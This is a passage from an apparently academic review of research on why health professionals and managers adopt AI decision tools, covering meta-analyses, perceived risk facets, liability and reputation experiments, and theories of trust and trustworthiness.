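Trust accounts for 20 points of the explained variation in that model, but the total is only about ten points higher than in the model without trust. About half of trust's share therefore seems to be variation that the UTAUT predictors already explained without it, though the comparison is rough because the models use somewhat different samples. How much of this overlap reflects the wording of the trust items is a separate question.

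The rule for dividing credit also does not account for cause and effect. If clinicians trust a system because they expect it to improve their work, some of the credit assigned to trust belongs to performance expectancy.

### Newer pooled analyses

*The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis, includes that possibility in its model. It pooled 55 samples of health professionals and students, with 32,829 participants in all. The direct path from performance expectancy to intention was estimated at 0.312 (interval 0.185 to 0.425), and the indirect path through trust at 0.100. The total effect is therefore about 0.41, roughly a quarter of which passes through trust.

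Effort expectancy remained a weaker predictor than performance expectancy, with a direct path of 0.184 and an indirect effect of 0.119. Perceived risk had no significant path to intention once the model included the other beliefs. Pham and colleagues also found no significant difference between students and practising professionals in how the beliefs were linked, so the mixing of the two groups in these meta-analyses is less of a concern.

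The model's CFI of 1.000 is weak evidence for the model, because it leaves out only one of the possible links between its constructs and was therefore almost certain to reproduce the correlations. Between 97 and 99 percent of the variation in the pooled correlations reflected real differences between samples rather than chance, so the average of 0.312 may be a poor prediction for any particular hospital.

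In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) pooled 40 studies of AI acceptance among adults and report that usefulness and performance expectancy influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. The difference from studies that find a direct effect may come from including attitude. People who think a system will help them at work will probably like it, so adding attitude as a mediator can account for much of what would otherwise appear as a direct effect.

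The effect seems to be about the same size for health technology in general. In *Determinants of Health Care Technology Adoption*, Thanthrige, Lu and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of technologies including patient records, telemedicine and phone apps, with patients among the respondents. In the 35 studies based on UTAUT, the path from performance expectancy to intention was 0.304, almost the same as in Pham and colleagues' analysis. The other three UTAUT predictors had paths between 0.105 and 0.177. The path from intention to use was only 0.199, which is another reason for caution about the very high correlation between intention and use in clinical AI surveys.

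Results vary more across single surveys, because a predictor's rank depends partly on what else the researchers measured. In *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey in Saudi Arabia, performance expectancy was the strongest predictor of intention in every professional group. Another Saudi survey, *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* (2026), measured respondents' knowledge of AI, which had a path coefficient of 0.505 to intention, compared with 0.229 for performance expectancy.

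### Fit between the task and the tool

One likely reason some clinicians expect more from a tool than others do is the support available to them. Dingel and colleagues found that clinicians with better facilitating conditions had higher performance expectancy (0.38), which in turn was associated with stronger intention to use the tool (0.53), giving facilitating conditions an indirect effect of 0.20 on intention. This makes sense because a program is less likely to improve anyone's work if nobody can fix it when it breaks.

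Another candidate is task-technology fit, the degree to which a technology's functions match what a task requires. The late X-ray program is accurate but fits its task poorly, because the task requires an answer before treatment. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Clinicians’ Intentions and Influencing Factors*, studied fit among 247 clinicians at three large Shanghai hospitals between December 2023 and March 2024. The system they studied suggests diagnoses from patients' complaints, histories and physical signs. On a 5-point scale, the clinicians' average ratings were 4.14 for performance expectancy and 1.80 for perceived risk.

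Zheng and colleagues tested ten paths.

| From | To | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Task characteristics | Task-technology fit | 0.168 |
| Technology characteristics | Task-technology fit | 0.749 |
| Task-technology fit | Performance expectancy | 0.508 |
| Task-technology fit | Perceived risk | −0.281 |
| Task-technology fit | Ease of use | 0.692 |
| Ease of use | Perceived risk | −0.377 |
| Perceived risk | Performance expectancy | −0.308 |
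| Performance expectancy | Intention to use | 0.228 |
| Ease of use | Intention to use | 0.108 (not significant) |
| Perceived risk | Intention to use | −0.579 |

The model explained 65.8 percent of the variation in intention. It has no direct path from fit to intention, so fit can act only through other beliefs. Its total effect on performance expectancy is 0.675, made up of the direct 0.508 and another 0.167 that comes from lower perceived risk. Multiplying the coefficients along every route from fit to intention and adding them up gives

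0.15 (last step through performance expectancy) + 0.31 (through perceived risk) + 0.07 (through ease of use) ≈ 0.54

By this estimate, clinicians who thought the system suited their work were considerably more willing to use it. Lower perceived risk accounted for about twice as much of this effect as higher expected performance. Thanthrige and colleagues pooled 15 studies of task-technology fit in health care and found a path coefficient of 0.271 from fit to intention, so the Shanghai figure is relatively high.

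A more serious problem is that Zheng and colleagues' working definition of fit is almost word for word the definition of performance expectancy. They define fit as the degree to which a clinician believes that using the system "would enhance his or her job performance". If the items follow this definition, the path of 0.508 between fit and performance expectancy partly reflects people agreeing with two versions of the same statement.

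The causal direction is also debatable. Zheng and colleagues assume that perceived risk lowers performance expectancy, while in Choudhury's model of the blood calculator, performance expectancy lowers perceived risk. Both directions are plausible, and a survey that measures all the variables at the same time can't show which is right.

Zheng and colleagues call accuracy a "pivotal determinant" of adoption, although it is not one of the seven constructs in their model. They also name poor integration into daily work as the main factor limiting performance expectancy. The evidence for this is fairly thin. When they asked 48 clinicians what was wrong with the system, ten responses concerned efficient use within a busy workflow, ten concerned personalized interaction, and 28 concerned the system's safety and the lack of explanations for its decisions. The workflow complaint is still useful because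 it concerns something a hospital could change.

### Accuracy figures and hands-on experience

Experiments can test whether information about a system changes how people use its advice. If performance expectancy depended mostly on accuracy, telling professionals that a system is accurate should make them follow its advice more often.

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports that 180 radiologists in the United States and Vietnam took part, and that the researchers told them at the start that the AI was highly accurate. Earlier tests had found it better than two out of three radiologists. Yet according to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists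 gave them too little weight.

The radiologists also failed to account for the overlap between their own assessments and the AI's predictions. Both are based on the same image, so when they agree, the AI's prediction is not a fully independent second opinion. Since every participant heard that the AI was accurate, the experiment can't show whether this information increased their reliance on it, only that they still relied on it too little.

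*Learning from an Unknown DGP* also reports a new experiment, in which the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability. The estimates suggest that people who believed the AI was more accurate gave its recommendation more weight. But telling people that an AI is accurate may not be enough to convince them.

Interviews with primary care doctors suggest that a high accuracy figure can give doctors confidence in an AI tool's results. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), one doctor recalled being told at a briefing that the tool's sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays it detects, was quite high. This reassured the doctor that an X-ray reported as normal probably was normal.

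That inference is reasonable for the X-rays the tool reports as normal, but not for the ones it flags. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and that the tool detects 95 percent of these and correctly clears 80 percent of the normal ones. It will report 770 X-rays as normal and be right about 768 of them. It will also flag 230 as abnormal, but only 38 of those will be. A doctor who heard only about the tool's high sensitivity might greatly overestimate how often its flags are correct.

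Some of these doctors gained confidence when the tool's output matched their own reading. Agreement is a reasonable sign that a tool isn't making obvious mistakes, but a tool that always agreed with the doctor would never improve a decision. A tool would justify high performance expectancy by being right when the doctor is wrong, and the doctor can identify those cases only by finding out later what the patient had.

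Even prompt feedback may not be enough. In their main task, Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The physicians saw the result immediately after each decision. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

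Participants gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer for both groups was 50. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

The physicians' own treatment choices help explain why they stayed mistaken despite the evidence. At those treatment rates, a typical physician would see about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 14 among the other 30, simply because more patients in the first group got the drug. The physician would also leave only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. In a second experiment, the physicians did not notice that the drug had no effect.

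Neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. In practice, clinicians know much more about their patients than a label, so they might catch such an error sooner, but they rarely learn the outcome right after each decision.

Professionals also can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which recommendations are wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, lists feedback on the system's performance and signals of its certainty among the factors that influence whether clinicians' trust matches the AI's competence. Signals attached to a single piece of advice can strongly influence clinicians, but they can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with advice from a language model. When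 a physician's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the physician adopted the advice 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent with one. When the physician was right and the advice was wrong, a citation cut the share who resisted the advice from 92 to 35 percent.

Professionals can also rely too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 86 percent of the time, but adopted correct advice in only 10 percent of the cases they had got wrong. The researchers concluded that professionals need to be convinced of such systems' value. That would lead the dermatologists to accept more correct advice, but if they could not tell good advice from bad, they would also follow more bad advice.

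## Perceived risk

Perceived risk, the belief that using a system may bring harm or loss, depends on how likely the loss seems and how serious it would be. Suppose one AI tool sends 20 patients in 1,000 for an unnecessary repeat scan, and another misses a fatal bleed in one patient in 1,000. A doctor asked which tool is riskier could reasonably choose the first because it causes a loss more often, or the second because the loss is much worse, depending on how the question is worded.

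In the meta-analysis by Dingel and colleagues, perceived risk had a pooled correlation of only −0.21 with intention to use AI, which amounts to about 4 percent of the variation in intention. This result is hard to explain partly because researchers use "perceived risk" to refer to very different losses.

### Loss of what, and for whom

Consumer researchers were already dividing perceived risk into separate kinds, or facets, in the 1960s. Featherman and Pavlou (2002) applied the idea to online bill payment in *Predicting E-Services Adoption*, the conference version of their 2003 article. In their study, 214 business students tried a demonstration of such a service for 25 minutes, then rated, on 7-point scales, how likely the service was to cause each kind of loss and how important that loss would be. The last column multiplies the two averages, a rough way to combine likelihood and severity.

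| Facet | Likelihood | Importance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3.79 | 6.16 | 23.3 |
| Performance (the service fails to work as promised) | 3.37 | 5.98 | 20.2 |
| Financial | 2.71 | 6.22 | 16.9 |
| Time | 2.96 | 5.26 | 15.6 |
| Psychological (feeling foolish or frustrated) | 2.36 | 3.63 | 8.6 |
| Social (losing status) | 1.98 | 3.17 | 6.3 |

These students rated losing money as the most important loss but thought it fairly unlikely, so it comes third in the last column. Featherman and Pavlou dropped social risk from their later analyses because it had so little in common with the other facets. They left out physical safety from the start because nobody in their pilot tests thought paying bills online could endanger a life.

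A list of risks for professionals who use AI advice has to start with safety and separate losses to the user from losses to other people. The students were judging risks to themselves, but a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool also puts the patient at risk.

| Loss | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient or client | The patient or client | The AI overlooks a tumour and treatment starts late |
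| Legal liability | The professional, the employer or an insurer | A patient sues a doctor who overrode correct advice |
| Reputation | The professional | Colleagues think less of a doctor who consults AI |
| Privacy | Mostly the patient or client | Medical records leak from the AI company |
| Skill | The professional, and later patients | A trainee never learns to read scans unaided |
| Job | The professional | A hospital hires fewer radiologists |

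Professionals don't worry about these risks equally. In *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, a survey of 600 physicians published in 2026, 52 percent agreed that AI treatment errors could endanger lives, and 51 percent agreed that AI diagnostic errors could delay treatment. Only 28.5 percent agreed that AI taking over clinical roles caused anxiety, and 42 percent disagreed.

Questionnaires often omit the severity of a loss. Dingel and colleagues quote an item about software that outlines tumours, which begins "There is a possibility of malfunction and performance failure". Almost anyone who knows how software works could agree with that, so someone who expects a trivial fault once a year might give the same answer as someone who expects frequent, dangerous ones.

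### Perceived threat among UK managers

The clearest sign that the facets behave differently comes from a survey of 269 managers at medium-sized and large UK firms, reported in *Understanding managers' attitudes and behavioral intentions towards using artificial intelligence* (Cao, Duan and colleagues, 2021). In early 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, the managers judged AI for organisational decisions in general.

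Cao and colleagues combined UTAUT with technology threat avoidance theory, which explains why people avoid technologies they see as dangerous. Their model adds perceived threat and two personal concerns to the usual acceptance factors. Personal development concern is the worry that relying on AI will stop managers from learning from experience, which is close to a worry about losing skills. Personal wellbeing concern covers anxiety and stress.

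The total effects in the table include the part that passes through attitude, which had a path of 0.274 to intention.

| Belief | Path to attitude | Path to intention | Total effect on intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 0.410 | 0.134 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.194 | 0.051 (not significant) | 0.10 |
| Perceived threat | −0.122 | −0.083 (not significant) | −0.12 |
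| Personal wellbeing concern | −0.229 | −0.129 | −0.19 |
| Personal development concern | −0.070 (not significant) | −0.220 | −0.24 |

The model explained 62 percent of the variation in intention. Neither peer influence (0.126) nor facilitating conditions (−0.029) had a significant direct path. By the model's estimates, concern about personal development mattered about twice as much as perceived threat and about as much as performance expectancy.

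The simple correlations with intention differ even more, at −0.21 for perceived threat and −0.63 for development concern. The two worries were almost uncorrelated (0.02), so managers who were afraid of AI's risks were about as likely as others to worry about their own learning. That is odd for two scales that both measure fear, and worth checking against the raw data.

The wording of the items may also make the personal concerns look stronger than they are. Cao and colleagues kept only two items for development concern, and one of them begins "I hesitate to use AI". A manager who hesitates to use AI will report a weaker intention to use it, whatever the reason for the hesitation. For wellbeing concern, they dropped the items about feeling anxious, redundant, useless and inferior. The two they kept measure whether AI makes the manager feel relaxed and increases job satisfaction. Because the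 scores are reversed, a manager who merely finds AI dull would score as concerned.

The model also doesn't really separate likelihood from severity. The path coefficients to perceived threat were 0.458 from the belief that AI will probably make bad decisions and 0.329 from what Cao and colleagues call perceived severity. But the severity items measure whether respondents think AI may amplify discrimination, work from the wrong objective or perform poorly for lack of training, not how bad they think these problems would be.

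### Two surveys in Saudi Arabia

A much newer survey, *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, found no link between perceived risk and intention. In March 2026, 521 health professionals in Saudi Arabia answered its questionnaire. Their average for perceived risk was 3.29 on a 5-point scale, and 37 percent agreed overall that AI was risky. They worried mainly about diagnostic errors and legal responsibility, and less about losing their jobs.

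A one-point difference in perceived risk was associated with a 0.013-point difference in intention to use AI (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.07), after adjustment for the four UTAUT beliefs and some background characteristics. The association was close to zero for physicians, nurses, administrators and allied health staff alike. The researchers conclude that hospitals would gain more users by demonstrating that AI is useful than by talking about its safety. That approach may increase adoption, but it doesn't justify spending less on preventing the diagnostic errors these professionals worry about.

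The adjustment may also hide part of the influence of risk. If a nurse expects little from a system because it might be wrong, the regression counts the resulting reluctance as an effect of low performance expectancy. Cao and colleagues' direct path from perceived threat may understate the influence of threat for the same reason.

*Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* reports a different result. Among its 119 professionals and students, perceived risk was the main barrier in the model, with a path coefficient of −0.185 to intention. This estimate is less precise than the larger survey's because the sample was small and recruited partly through participants' own contacts. But both surveys date from 2026 and cover the same country's health system, so national culture or older technology is unlikely to explain the difference.

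### Legal liability

The share of professionals who worry about legal responsibility varies widely between surveys. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled four surveys and estimated that 38 percent of respondents worried about accountability for misdiagnosis, with individual surveys ranging from 12 to 85 percent. Two of the surveys drew on similar respondents in the same country. In one, 77 percent were familiar with AI and 19 percent had this worry, while in the other, 28 percent were familiar and 85 percent had it. Familiarity may reduce the worry, but two surveys are not enough to establish that. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout* (2026), 41 percent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing responsibility with the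 manufacturer.

Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan and was being sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a missed brain bleed:

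| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56 percent |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50 percent |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33 percent |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75 percent |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version, but the mistake looked much worse when the radiologist had overridden a correct AI. In court, the AI's finding is evidence that the bleed could have been detected.

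Bernstein and others then tested whether it matters how the radiologist works with the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The extra reading didn't change the outcome for the patient, but it showed that the radiologist had made an independent effort.

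These experiments concern radiologists who were wrong to disagree with the AI. In treatment decisions, an AI may also recommend something other than standard care. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used a case in which chemotherapy harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. In 2023 and 2024 they asked 1,202 laypeople in the United States, 1,358 laypeople in Germany and 248 German physicians whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts leave the judgement to juries. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher means more reasonable.

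| Dose the physician gave | What the AI had recommended | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the highest of the physicians' ratings, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

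The first two rows describe the same treatment, and so do the last two. US laypeople rated either treatment 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI supported it. For German physicians, the AI's support made the most difference when the dose was nonstandard (0.76 points), but it made hardly any difference to German laypeople in that case.

When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, the physician had to depart from either the AI's advice or usual practice, and the ratings for the two choices were similar. Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings statistically equivalent, but for the German physicians the interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to 0.67, so a fairly large preference for following the AI is possible.

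Professionals thus seem to have good reason to fear liability if they override advice that turns out to be right, especially if the advice matched standard care. They have less reason to fear being sued for following the AI, since no group rated accepting its advice as clearly less reasonable than rejecting it.

All these experiments start from a patient who has already come to harm. A professional's overall exposure also depends on how often harm occurs, as Tacconelli and colleagues point out. Suppose that radiologists working alone miss 40 bleeds a year. With AI they miss 20, of which the AI had flagged ten. If every miss went to trial and jurors decided as they did in Bernstein's first experiment, the expected number of lost cases would be

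without AI: 40 × 0.56 ≈ 22

with AI: (10 × 0.75) + (10 × 0.50) ≈ 13

The numbers of missed bleeds are invented, but they show that AI can make an individual mistake harder to defend while reducing a department's total liability.

Fear of liability may also lower professionals' intention to use AI while increasing their reliance on it. A radiologist who worries that the AI will leave a record of every disagreement might prefer not to have it, but once the hospital has installed it, the same worry is a reason to go along with whatever it flags. Grayson Baird, a researcher on both radiology experiments, warns that this pressure leads to extra tests, which cost money and cause patients anxiety and discomfort.

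### Reputation among colleagues and patients

Colleagues can think less of a doctor for using AI even when nothing goes wrong. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed each of 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three descriptions of a physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a 7-point scale, the clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main tool for deciding.

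The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for accurate assessments (4.30). They apparently thought less of a colleague who relied on the tool even though they thought it could help. The experiment ran in August and September 2024, and opinions may have softened as AI has become more common. It included only volunteers from a single hospital system.

Patients seem to react in the same way, though less strongly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 when AI was not mentioned and 3.66 when the physician used it for diagnosis. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16, and it fell to 3.32 even when the physician used AI only for administration. Many physicians expect a reaction like this. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, covers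 surveys in which 53 to 57 percent of respondents thought that AI could harm their relationship with patients.

Whether a doctor's use of AI lowers patients' trust depends on how the doctor uses it. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine themselves as patients at an eye clinic. Average trust in the doctor's decision was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly. In a second experiment with 570 people, trust dropped again when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's diagnosis together, but not when the doctor assessed the images first.

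Forming a judgement before looking at the AI's output seems to help with jurors and patients, and clinicians judged a colleague more favourably when the colleague used AI only as a check. But it takes more time, which reduces the efficiency that makes AI attractive.

An AI that checks work automatically may avoid giving the impression that the professional needs help. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine being patients during an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Participants rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked without AI or had to ask it for help. Visible mistakes lowered the technician's ratings, even though the mistakes were corrected before the scan ended.

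### Why the link with intention is weak

One common suggestion is that perceived risk affects intention through trust rather than directly, because people who see less risk trust the system more, and trust then predicts their intention. This could explain why Pham and colleagues found no significant path from risk to intention once their model included trust, but not the pooled −0.21, which is a simple correlation and so already includes any influence that risk has through trust. To test the suggestion, researchers would have to estimate the path from risk to intention in the same sample with and without trust. The larger Saudi survey found no link even though its model did not include trust, while the smaller one found a link with trust included.

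A second possibility is that most respondents see so little risk that there is not enough variation to study. If the true correlation were −0.40 in the whole profession, but ratings in a sample varied only half as much, the expected correlation in that sample would be

(−0.40 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.40² + 0.40² × 0.5²) ≈ −0.21

The surveys described so far give this explanation little support. If it were correct, links between perceived risk and acceptance should be weaker in samples with low, uniform risk ratings, but the surveys suggest the reverse. Users of the blood calculator and the Shanghai clinicians gave very low risk ratings, yet both studies reported sizeable negative paths. The larger Saudi survey had ratings near the middle of the scale and found no such link. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models.

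People may also accept a risk they recognise because they expect a larger benefit, as patients do when they agree to surgery. In *Perceptions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among frontline physicians and physicians' assistants*, a 2024 survey in Kansas often cited as evidence for this, 49.2 percent of respondents were concerned that AI's medical decisions may be inadequate, and 50.8 percent would consider using AI tools. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't show how many of the concerned respondents would consider using AI. Since the two percentages add up to 100, it is possible that none would.

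A 2018 survey that Cao and colleagues cite is slightly more informative. It found that 73 percent of business respondents hoped AI would do some of their current tasks and 33 percent feared it, so at least 6 percent must have felt both. In the larger Saudi survey, administrators had the highest average scores for both perceived risk (3.46 out of 5) and intention (4.39). Measuring risk, benefit and intention in the same people would give better evidence. If professionals do accept risks in return for benefits, perceived risk should affect intention less among those who expect a lot from the system.

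The remaining explanation is that a single score for perceived risk mixes losses that have different effects. Suppose that fear of harming patients has a correlation of −0.40 with intention, and that fear of legal trouble has a correlation of +0.10 because some doctors expect AI to protect them in court. If the two fears correlate at 0.30 with each other, their average will have a correlation with intention of

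(−0.40 + 0.10) / √(2 + 2 × 0.30) ≈ −0.19

A researcher who saw only the combined score would conclude that risk hardly matters, although fear of harming patients matters a good deal.

This explanation has the most support of the four. Among the UK managers, one worry was much more closely related to intention than another, though the wording of the items may have exaggerated the gap. The experiments on liability and reputation also show that professionals can have good reasons to fear both ignoring AI and using it. A direct test would need a survey that measures each loss separately and records who would bear it. The explanation would be supported if the losses differed in the size or direction of their links with intention. If every loss had the same weak link, mixing them could not be the reason.

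## Trust and perceived trustworthiness

Among clinicians, trust had the highest pooled correlation with intention to use AI, but many studies don't define trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), a rapid review, found an explicit definition in only 35 percent of the studies it covered, and no two definitions were the same. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the experiment with dermatologists, trust means a physician's belief that a system is reliable. Other researchers would call that belief a reason to trust the system, and use "trust" only for a willingness to depend on it. A doctor can believe that a tool is right 95 percent of the time and still be unwilling to depend on it without a check when a missed tumour could be fatal.

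### Willingness to be vulnerable

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person, whether or not the person can monitor or control that party. Research on AI often borrows this definition. Trust in this sense is a state of mind and involves no risk by itself. A supervisor who is willing to let an employee handle an important account alone trusts the employee, but takes a risk only by handing over the account. With AI decision support, professionals take that risk when they rely on the system.

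Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation, confidence and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for doing any harm. The employee risks little, so cooperating requires no trust. A radiologist who uses an AI tool but still reads every scan in full similarly risks little and does not need to trust the tool.

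The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence. People have confidence when they don't consider the alternatives, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. They trust when they recognise that the other party could let them down and go ahead anyway. A doctor who has never imagined that the laboratory's software could mix up two samples has confidence in it rather than trust.

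Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that predictability makes employees less willing to bring it. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that a program always misses very small tumours can predict its behaviour but has no reason to rely on it to find them.

Trustworthiness is a property of the party that someone might trust. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity, and add propensity to trust, a trait of the person doing the trusting. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) is a meta-analysis of 132 samples that measures how closely each of these four is related to trust in leaders and coworkers. The correlations in the table are corrected for measurement error.

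| Predictor of trust | Meaning | Wording from a questionnaire | Correlation with trust | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The other party has the skills for the task | "is well qualified" | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | The other party wants to do me good, apart from any profit | "is very concerned with my welfare" | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | The other party follows principles I find acceptable | "has a strong sense of justice" | 0.62 | 0.15 |
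| Propensity to trust | I am generally willing to trust others | "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises" | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Integrity's association with trust shrinks the most when ability and benevolence are held constant, probably because people who think a colleague is honest also tend to think the colleague is capable and kind. These figures measure trust between people, so they don't show which qualities matter most for trust in a program.

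Any of the three qualities can be missing while the others are present. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. If the employee admitted a mistake, a mentor who is skilled and honest but has no attachment to the employee might use it to the company's advantage. A devoted mentor who doesn't understand the company could damage the employee's career. Ability is also specific to a task, so a survey that asks doctors whether they trust "AI" leaves out what they would be trusting it to do.

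People's propensity to trust matters most before they know anything about the other party. It may also affect how they interpret mixed evidence, such as when a manager treats one employee generously but deals dishonestly with everyone else. Early in a relationship, people also depend on what third parties tell them, and Mayer and colleagues expect this to make integrity especially important. People need more time to learn about benevolence because they see it in how the other party treats them personally.

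Experience then changes these judgements. If an employee handles a critical task well, the manager will think more highly of the employee's ability or character next time, and a failure has the opposite effect.

### Whether the scheme fits software

The 1995 definition applies only to an identifiable party that the person sees as acting by its own choice. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain. The farmer takes a risk but doesn't trust the weather, because the weather is not a party to any relationship. In their view, the farmer's opinion of weather forecasters doesn't make this a case of trust either, because forecasters don't control the rain. That opinion only changes how risky planting seems.

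A program that estimates the chance of cancer looks more like a forecast than an employee. It doesn't control the tumour, and most doctors presumably don't think it chooses its answers. On a strict reading, a doctor's high opinion of the program would be a belief about risk rather than trust.

But the reasoning behind the forecast example seems to apply too broadly. A human radiologist also only supplies information about a tumour, yet a surgeon who operates because of the radiologist's report is plainly trusting a colleague. The important difference between the radiologist and the program is volition, since the radiologist could have chosen to be careless or dishonest.

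One way around the problem is to translate the three qualities into ones a machine can have. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a translation by the automation researchers Lee and See. Ability becomes performance, or how well the system achieves the user's goals. Benevolence becomes purpose, which covers whether the system seems well disposed towards the user. Integrity becomes process, or whether the system's algorithms suit the situation. Other researchers use functionality, helpfulness and reliability instead.

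Ability means almost the same thing in both translations, but the other qualities lose much of their meaning. Reliability, in the sense of working the same way every time, is close to predictability, which isn't enough for trust. Employees may be able to predict that their boss will punish anyone who brings bad news, but that doesn't make them trust the boss. A program can also have helpful features even if no one cared about its users.

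The alternative is to look for benevolence and integrity in the people and organisations behind the software. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) partly takes this approach by listing ability, "intention benevolence" and "process integrity" as the relevant attributes, since an intention has to belong to somebody. Singh and Mayer go further and argue that nobody can judge an AI system's trustworthiness without considering the organisations that apply it. They propose a scorecard covering fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency.

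In *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, a focus-group study in Germany, some physicians wanted AI that was not developed for profit, because they feared that a profit motive could compromise its integrity. A questionnaire about functionality, helpfulness and reliability would not measure this concern.

However, including the people behind the software makes the answers harder to interpret. A low rating for "I trust this system" could reflect doubts about the program, its developer or the hospital that bought it. If clinicians distrusted an accurate program because its developer had sold patient data, publishing better accuracy figures would not address their doubts.

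### Judging trustworthiness from cues

Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of a system's qualities, while actual trustworthiness is the extent to which the system has those qualities. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model by Schlicker and colleagues describes how the two can differ. People can't observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as an accuracy figure, an explanation, a company's logo or a colleague's opinion.

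Suppose that a program classifies melanomas with 95 percent accuracy on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin. A dermatologist with many dark-skinned patients could judge it correctly only if four conditions hold:

- **Relevance:** the cue must reflect how good the program is, as separate accuracy figures for dark and light skin do and a popular brand name mostly does not.
- **Availability:** the developer must publish the separate figures.
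- **Detection:** the dermatologist must notice them, which is unlikely if they are behind an inconspicuous link.
- **Utilisation:** the dermatologist must give them enough weight, instead of being swayed by how human the program seems.

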